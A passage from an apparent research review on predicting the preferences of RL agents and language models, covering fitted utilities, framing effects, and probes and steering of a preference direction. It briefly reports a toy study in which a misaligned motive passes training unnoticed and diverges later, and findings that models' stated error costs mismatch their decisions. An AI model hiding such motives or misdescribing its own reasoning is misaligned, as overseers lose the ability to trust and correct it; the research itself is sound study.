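In the mazes, an early value survives because later training does not change it. Training can also strengthen a tendency that the reward does not favour. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a weighted mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only the weights. Under idealised gradient training, policies that earn less than the maximum reward lose all their weight. If two policies both earn the maximum, the ratio of the initially larger weight to the smaller one keeps growing.

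This happens because each policy's update is proportional to its current weight times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose two policies each receive a reward of 1 and start with weights of 10% and 5%, while a policy that receives no reward has the remaining 85%. The average reward is 0.15, so the updates are 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425, and the gap between the two rewarded policies widens. Among equally rewarded policies, this kind of training favors the one that starts with the most weight, so an observer who knew the starting weights could predict which one would win.

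*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by Geodesic, a research group that includes Young, applies this to motives that produce the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. It simulated three runs that began with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive. The runs behaved indistinguishably throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in the new situation. Geodesic warns that these toy models don't prove that language models learn this way. Researchers have begun to measure such pressures directly in language models, as in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

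### The fitted saliency matrix

Brown and Young restrict S to entries on and above the diagonal, which leaves 55 numbers. Adding τ and a common starting value for w gives 57 numbers to fit, and all 298 agents share them. An outer optimisation adjusts them until the simulated agents' choices match the real agents' choices as closely as possible.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is about 1.43, much lower than the 4 in the example. At that value, the model reaches its training goal in about 81% of episodes. The starting value for w is −0.372, so a simulated agent begins with a slight tendency to reach nothing.

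The product SSᵀ measures how much training on one feature raises the value of another. Its diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, and 3.5 for diamond, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Shape usually outweighs colour, but red outweighs diamond, as it did for the agent trained on a red diamond. Some off-diagonal entries are also large. Training on a diamond raises the value of circles, which were never goals, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

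With these numbers, the projection formula predicts the agent's choice between any pair of objects. After training on a red cross, a blue cross is worth about 0.57 and a red diamond about −0.94. In a maze with both, the predicted chances are 56% for the blue cross, 12% for the red diamond and 32% for neither. If the agent reaches one of them, it should be the cross about 82% of the time. The preference has the same direction as in the simplified example but is weaker, and the agent often reaches neither object. Brown and Young found that real agents also ignored most objects, though less so when trained on more features.

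### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young compared the method with four altered versions. One makes S diagonal, so training on one feature can't affect any other. A memoryless version uses only the last training stage, and a simultaneous version uses both stages but ignores their order. A quadratic version, also with a diagonal S, gives values to combinations of features. The table shows the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for perfect predictions. For "New histories", Brown and Young fitted the model to three quarters of the training histories and tested it on the rest.

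| Model | Numbers fitted | All data | New histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Simultaneous | 57 | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Quadratic | 67 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Diagonal S | 12 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless | 57 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

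The loss is only slightly higher for agents with new training histories, so the method has not just memorised the agents used to fit it. It also generalised from agents trained without distractors to agents trained with them, with a loss of 0.154.

The last column is the most demanding test, because a model fitted only to one-stage agents has no data on how a second stage changes preferences and must predict this from its simulation of training. The full method's loss was about half that of assigning equal chances. One-stage agents have no earlier stage and no order of stages, so the simultaneous and memoryless versions should learn much the same S from them as the full method does. Their higher losses on two-stage agents therefore come mainly from how they combine the stages. Forgetting the first stage adds about 0.08 to the loss, and ignoring the order adds about 0.017.

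Over the whole dataset, ignoring the order raises the average loss by only 0.002, less than the standard error of the losses on new histories. This average includes one-stage agents, for which order can't matter, and pairs of goals with no shared feature, for which it matters little. Brown and Young still concede that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. The evidence that early goals persist is much stronger than the evidence for their model's account of order.

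To find the lowest possible loss, Brown and Young also fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices, which no forecaster could do in advance. Fitting a separate value for every feature in every agent (2,980 values) gave a loss of 0.125, and no method that adds up feature values can do better. Fitting a separate value for every object in every agent (7,152 values) gave 0.092, the lowest loss any Boltzmann-rational model can reach. The first loss is higher because it assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Latent policy gradients achieve 89% of the improvement that additive values allow over predicting that either object is equally likely to be chosen.

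The individual forecasts are less exact than this suggests, because the predicted probability of an outcome could be off by as much as 20 percentage points on average. Brown and Young report that the model correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties. When they dropped the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%. The lower figure seems fairer to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also compare one object with another. An observer who knows only how an agent was trained can predict most of its preferences, but with about twice as many errors as an observer who has watched it choose among the same objects.

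### Other seeds and other objects

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and the mazes it trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed can affect which objects an agent prefers. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, changing only the seed, and then offered them a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred the red line as the green one, and many had no strong preference. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and the agents seem to have differed in which channel they used to find the line.

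Red, green and blue each occupy one channel in Brown and Young's mazes, but this may not avoid the problem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which is also visible in only one channel, the agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, they found exactly one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently.

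A method that predicts preferences from training history alone makes the same forecast for two agents with the same history, so it can't predict differences caused by the random seed. Some of the remaining loss in Brown and Young's results may come from these differences, but nobody can tell how much without repeated runs. Their many training histories make the average effects more trustworthy, since any one seed has little influence on them, but give less assurance about a single agent, which is what a developer would deploy.

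All the agents also had the same network design and training algorithm, and all trained in mazes with one or two stages. Brown and Young mention other research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals. A model that adds up feature values suits objects made of one colour and one shape, but it may not suit goals without such simple parts.

In all these comparisons, the held-out data came from new agents or new kinds of training, never from new objects. The pairs were unfamiliar to the agents, but the fitting procedure used other agents' choices among all 24 objects. Even the entries of S for green, circle and hollow diamond come from those choices. If someone added a star to the mazes, S would have no row for it, and Brown and Young would have to observe how some agents respond to stars before they could predict how the others would.

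## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

To learn how a maze agent ranks a star, an observer has to put a star in the maze. An observer can ask a language model about an option by describing it in words, even if nobody could stage it. Mazeika and colleagues used this approach in February 2025 to fit utilities to the answers of 23 models. Several studies in 2026 then tested whether such utilities also predict what models do.

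### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for. They estimated how likely the model is to choose an outcome from that outcome's share of the answers across both orders.

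Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. A program therefore selected which pairs to ask about next, concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities were similar so far and on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². (This σ² has nothing to do with the logistic function σ.) The chance of choosing x over y is the chance that x's draw is the higher one:

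P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose x has mean 1.2 and variance 0.36, and y has mean 0.4 and variance 0.28. The means differ by 0.8, and the variances sum to 0.64, whose square root is also 0.8. The model therefore chooses x with probability Φ(0.8/0.8) = Φ(1), or about 84%. If y's variance were 2.20 instead, the probability would be Φ(0.8/1.6) = Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

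In the Boltzmann formula for the maze agents, a given difference in value always gives the same choice probability. The Thurstonian model also allows for outcomes about which a language model answers erratically. Neither formula can represent a cycle, because the option with the higher value or mean always has a probability above one half. The utilities can therefore fit well only if cycles are rare.

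### What the 2025 models preferred

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would have produced cycles in 25% of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out answers more accurately in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in larger models. This also held for events whose probabilities the model had to work out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the expected utility over the possible candidates.

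Another test used open questions instead of a choice between two options. One question was which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. Each answer was compared with the utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so 36.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to another format, but what a model says it would do in a hypothetical fire is still a stated preference.

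The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. For each group X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

*Utility Engineering* then finds the numbers of lives at which two curves reach the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model might deny this preference if asked directly, since the ratio is calculated from the curves and not taken from any single answer.

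A model can have a large exchange rate between two groups while only weakly preferring one of them, if its answers barely depend on the number of lives. If the groups have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so a rate of ten requires a gap of about 2.3a between the curves. With a = 1, this is a large gap. With a = 0.1, it is only 0.23, and if the two variances add up to 0.64 as above, the model would pick the favoured group about 61% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

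All these results date from 2025 and come from models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Later studies have applied the same method to newer models.

### New pairs of familiar outcomes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The four types of outcome were lives saved among people of different religions, lives saved among people of different nationalities, lives saved among animals of different species, and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

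This result has the same limit as the maze agents' Elo scores, because the held-out pairs were new combinations of outcomes already in the data. The curves for lives saved can also give a utility for a number of lives that nobody asked about, assuming the logarithmic shape continues to hold, but they give no utility for a country missing from the data.

The same limit applies to an experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training and test questions both paired outcomes from the same set of 373.

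An observer can usually find out how a language model values a new outcome by asking about that outcome as well. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that estimate an outcome's utility from the model's activations. It is harder to predict from a model's answers about outcomes how it will act to bring them about.

### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman tested this extension by using the outcomes as incentives. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

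A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, entries written for high-utility outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman also tried three other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
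|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while high-utility outcomes had no clear effect in any of them. The result for harmful outcomes matters most for interpreting this, because it shows that the models' writing responded to what winning would bring about.

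The experiment does not rule out smaller or more specific effects. Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes, 300 for each combination of model and task. With only 300, a win rate had to reach about 59% to count as a clear effect under their strict statistical test. Many of the outcomes at both ends of the rankings were also good, since three of the four types involved saving lives. Models might work equally hard for any acceptable cause and less hard for a harmful one.

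Other kinds of behaviour seem to follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A ranking that predicts one kind of behaviour may therefore not predict the others.

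### Stated costs and the costs that explain decisions

Zhou and Ackerman started from answers and looked for their effects on behaviour. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead started from decisions and looked for preferences that would explain them. They used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition.

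Yamin and colleagues needed this estimate because different beliefs can lead to the same decision under different preferences. They described preferences by three costs: c_FP for a false alarm, c_FN for a missed illness and c_defer for deferring. The expected costs of the three decisions are then:

- diagnose: (1 − p) c_FP
- rule out: p c_FN
- defer: c_defer

Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.5, and let p be the probability of illness. At p = 0.1, the expected losses are 0.9 for diagnosing the illness, 0.4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should rule it out. At p = 0.3 they are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so it should defer. At p = 0.6 they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the illness. Yamin and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula to find the losses that best explained the models' decisions.

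The models were also asked directly how they weighed the different errors. The table shows how often each set of error weights, combined with the model's own probability estimates, implied the decision the model made. "High" and "Minimal" refer to how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

| Model | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
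| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All the models tended to overstate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because they were fitted to the same decisions used to score them. Some of the scores may also be easy to achieve. In some tasks a model deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero explains that without showing how the model weighs the two errors. Even so, for three of the four models, the model's own account matched its decisions much less often than the inferred costs did.

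Yamin and colleagues also ran a stronger test of the inferred costs by checking whether they predict decisions under new prompts. They told the models to use particular costs, and calculated how much each instruction should improve the models' decisions if it changed their costs but not their beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. When the researchers instead supplied the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones.

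The second forecast failed because adding a probability to the prompt changed the models' beliefs and also made them act as though deferring carried a larger penalty. Re-estimating the penalties from decisions under the new prompts raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75. This helps explain what the prompts did, but the higher correlations don't measure advance prediction, because an observer can re-estimate the penalties only after seeing the decisions.

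### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw two tasks, named its choice on the first line of its response, and then had to do that task.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with exactly twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, models generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers can't explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of task.

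In another experiment, models chose between pairs of questions drawn from Quora and from a set that Wang and colleagues designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. The designed questions ranked highest for nearly every model. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked categories was typically over 600 Elo points, and a gap of 600 means the model would choose the higher-ranked category about 97% of the time.

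Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, giving odds of about six to one against a model choosing it over an otherwise similar question. Such feature scores could, in principle, predict choices between new questions, as the scores for colour and shape did for new pairs in the mazes. But it is much harder to agree on whether an answer is unwelcome than on whether an object is red. The 20 models agreed only moderately when they labelled the questions, and feature scores based on a model's own labels had a correlation of 0.64 with those based on the majority's labels.

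In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models were not told this before choosing.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between Quora questions, in line with what Mazeika and colleagues found for stated preferences. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured the first or second position. For the professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that coherence grows with capability is therefore stronger for the Quora questions than for the professional tasks.

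In this design, the model's choice determines what it does next, which removes one gap between stating a preference and acting on it. But the design provides no evidence that a model would abandon a tedious task a user had assigned, or do it badly, because those actions differ from picking one of two tasks when prompted to choose.

### Separating preferences from poor decisions

A model that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others. It may also have failed to look ahead, or it may simply be repeating its previous move. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October, estimated preferences and such decision errors together. Their utility function, apart from a constant scale, is

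U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is an environmental outcome. θ_m is the weight on earnings, and a share θ_a of that weight goes to the partner's earnings. A positive θ_eq penalises inequality, and θ_env is the weight on E.

Five further numbers describe how the model turns this utility into choices: how reliably it picks better options, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random.

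Abels and colleagues fitted all of these to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. In the first, players contribute to a public good. In the second, they risk a collective loss if they contribute too little, and in the third, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The models also took 15 choice tests, most of them established in research on people, in which they divided money or gave it up for environmental causes.

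When the three models had no instructions about what to value, they all weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the tests, with θ_a near 0.5. But in every game, θ_a was close to zero.

This difference can reverse a forecast. Suppose that contributing one token to the public good returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor's earnings fall by 0.6 and the partner's rise by 0.8. If only earnings matter, the change in utility is proportional to

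−0.6(1 − θ_a) + 0.8θ_a = 1.4θ_a − 0.6

This is 0.1 at θ_a = 0.5, so the model should contribute, and −0.6 at θ_a = 0, so it should keep the token. In the actual games, all three models earned more for themselves in the final round than the tests predicted. The final round has no later rounds to plan for, so a failure to look ahead can't explain the discrepancy.

Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences and decision errors fitted to a model's choices in one game could predict its choices in another without refitting. They used 23 personas, each instructed to value certain outcomes. In most comparisons, including every transfer to the game with a collective loss, the transferred fits predicted choices at least as accurately as an ideal player that perfectly pursued the instructed preferences. They were slightly less accurate in a few cases, such as Qwen's transfer to the shared-resource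 game.

Instructions did not determine the preferences exactly either. Personas instructed to value only the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.88 in the public-goods game and 0.99 in the game with a collective loss, but only 0.42 in the game with a shared resource.

The transfer was also between fairly similar situations. All three games involved earnings, inequality and an environmental outcome, and the prompt disclosed the rule the partner would follow. Abels and colleagues concede that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They assume that a model plans ahead and usually picks the best option, and they depart from this assumption only as far as the choices require. The successful forecasts support the estimated preferences and errors taken together, but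 a different division between the two might have predicted the same play.

### Whether the question creates the preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged the exchange rates most directly, in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues used. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for 100% of the pairs, and every country received the same score.

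Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely constructed in response to the format of the question. They tested one model on one set of outcomes, and averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves. The forced-choice ranking was still not random, since GPT-4o repeatedly tended to favour certain countries when it had to choose. Each pair was presented in both orders, so a habit of favouring the first option would have cancelled out. GPT-4o did not express this preference for certain countries when it could decline. Which result is the better guide depends on whether the model can decline in the situation being predicted.

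In the same paper, Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models for reasons before a rating also changed which cover letters they favoured.

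Later studies found that framing can matter a great deal, though its effects vary. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presented seven models with the same high-stakes decisions, framed in terms of gains or losses. The recommendation changed category in 32.41% of 6,644 cases. When the framing moved from gains to losses, about 92% of these changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Reversals between "yes" and "no" were uncommon.

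*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found a much larger effect. In the study, 82 models received two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. Models chose option B in 4.3% of trials under one description and 68.8% under the other.

Some changes in context should change a model's choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user and inferred how much they would pay for features such as a harbour view. The larger models gave usable estimates, which rose when the user was on a company-paid business trip and fell when the user was a student on a budget. A good travel assistant should make these adjustments, so they are not evidence of incoherence. The smaller models consistently picked the first room whatever it offered,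 and some of their fitted values implied that they preferred to pay more.

The main reply to the evidence on framing is that an observer can average a model's choices over different framings. Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome was listed first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50% chance for each outcome. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without averaging. This supports their view that the habit expresses indifference rather than a complete lack of preferences.

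They also varied the wording, language, punctuation and option labels of the questions, and sometimes placed them after long passages of unrelated code. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But every version made the model choose one of two outcomes, so the test does not address the objection about a neutral option.

A strong correlation across a wide range of outcomes can also hide instability between similar ones. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every outcome. The correlation between two wordings would be about 0.96, yet two outcomes whose underlying utilities differ by 0.2 would appear in the wrong order about 24% of the time. None of these changes would reverse the ranking of a kayak and an asteroid impact, but they might reverse a comparison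 between lives in two countries. Exchange rates can magnify small differences of this kind.

Averaging over more wordings would reduce this noise and give a better estimate of the model's typical answer, but it would not necessarily help predict the answer to a particular prompt. In the voting experiment, option B's average share across the two descriptions is about 37%, which is 32 percentage points off the actual share under each description. To predict either vote, an observer would have to know which description the models will receive and how it affects their choice.

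## A preference direction inside Gemma and Qwen

The wording of a prompt can move a language model's choice far from its fitted utilities, so an observer might do better to look inside the network for a quantity that influences its choices as well as correlating with them. The observer could then measure that quantity for a new option, such as the household robot's fourth cup, in the context where the choice will arise.

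### Cheese channels in a maze network

An early attempt used a network trained to find cheese in mazes by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who also ran the CoinRun experiments. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances, including the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy.

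About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The most probable action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive number, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

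This control was only partial. In small mazes, the average per-step probability of following the path to a chosen square was 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

The channels also show where the cheese is, but not how strongly it attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues had to use statistics about the agent's behaviour to predict whether it would go to the cheese or the corner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the distance to the goal from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating grid worlds, with an average error of about three steps. A system needs that distance to navigate well, but the distance also doesn't show which of two goals the system would pursue.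 Predicting that requires a value that can be compared across options, like the ones Brown and Young inferred from their maze agents' choices.

### From task choices to a probe

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a value in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They used 6,000 tasks, including competition mathematics, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests. Each model was given two tasks at a time and chose which to complete. They then fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

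They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations at the end of the user's message. The activations came from the residual stream, a list of numbers (5,376 of them in Gemma) that each layer reads from and adds to. A linear probe turns this list, x, into an estimate of the task's utility:

μ̂ = w · x + b

The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Gilg and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to tune the fitting, and kept 1,000 for testing. They call w the preference vector. It defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a set of activations lies along that direction, the higher the estimated utility.

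In a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The table gives the correlations between estimated and fitted utilities.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks from a topic left out of the fitting | 0.834 | 0.872 |

If estimates and utilities followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.834 would mean that the estimates put two randomly chosen tasks in the right order about 81% of the time.

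This is a stronger result than predicting held-out pairs of familiar objects or outcomes. The probe gives a value for any task someone can write down, whereas Brown and Young's method could not value a star that no agent had met. However, the left-out topics still came from the same five collections of prompts, and the direction depends somewhat on the collection. When Gilg and colleagues removed one set of instructions and fitted everything again, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.705 with the old one, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

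An observer also has to show the model a new task to get a probe reading, and could instead let the model choose between tasks. The probe mainly saves work, since 1,000 new tasks need 1,000 readings but form 499,500 pairs. It would be more valuable where nobody can offer the model the choice, but the evidence for it comes from choices that Gilg and colleagues could offer.

### Reading the text or reading the evaluation

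A probe could predict utilities without detecting any evaluation. If a model usually prefers mathematics to marketing, a probe that only detects mathematics will do fairly well. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the same utilities, using the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. Probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations predicted the utilities better than the encoder-based probe, and the gap was larger on left-out topics.

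Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows why this comparison is needed. Static word vectors give each word a fixed list of numbers, based on the words it tends to appear with. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence, ignoring their order, sentences describing pain scored higher than matched controls about 85% to 88% of the time. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B choose between numbers with points and descriptions of pain or pleasure attached. A probe perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the earliest layers, but simple word counts also carried much of the signal. The prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", so perfect separation is weak evidence that the model evaluates anything.

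Keeping the task fixed and changing the preference is more informative. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" and compared the change in the probe's reading with the change in the model's choices. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. They also put a ten-sentence biography before the tasks and changed one sentence so that the character loved or hated a particular subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

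A reading taken under the actual prompt can therefore include some of the prompt's effect on the model's preferences, which fitted utilities miss. But these prompts stated the preference outright, so the result doesn't show that a reading could predict the effect of describing the same decision in terms of gains or losses.

Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe only to task choices, but it also gave true statements higher readings than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-14B. They derived one direction from the model's support for or opposition to value statements, and another from its judgements of simple alphabetical facts. Readings along the two had a correlation of 0.995, and steering along the first changed the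 model's answers to both evaluative and factual questions. A high reading may indicate something like general approval, so it would be a mistake to take it for a preference when the sentence doesn't describe an option.

### Steering Gemma's choices

To find out whether the direction can affect choices, Gilg and colleagues changed the activations while the model read the two tasks. For every token h_A in task A and h_B in task B, the change was

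h_A → h_A + cRw/‖w‖

h_B → h_B − cRw/‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the preference vector and R is the average length of an activation vector at that layer. With c = 0.06, the added vector is 6% as long as a typical activation. Task A should become more attractive when c is positive and less attractive when c is negative.

At layer 23 of Gemma, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = 0.06. Random directions of the same length had no effect. Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering against one could stop the model from ever choosing it, but steering toward it raised its chance only a little, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

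Gilg and colleagues chose 0.06 as the endpoint after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task they had used to select the layer. The exact figures may therefore slightly overstate the effect, but neither problem could plausibly account for such a large swing.

In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of the user's message and pasted them into the original run. Pasting at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed Gemma's choice more than half the time, but pasting at layer 24 or earlier, or at layer 35, almost never did. Steering the task descriptions, by contrast, worked mainly in layers 17 to 26. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks as it reads them and then store its choice at the end of the message, where later layers use it.

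The same method failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at six layers moved the chance of choosing the steered task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma at the same strength. Steering up to 40 times more strongly moved it by at most 0.17. Yet the probe predicted utilities better at the Qwen layer with the largest effect (0.946) than at the Gemma layer where steering worked (0.874). Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and other research has found that such models are harder to steer with a single direction. This may explain the failure, but ten pairs are too few to establish the reason.

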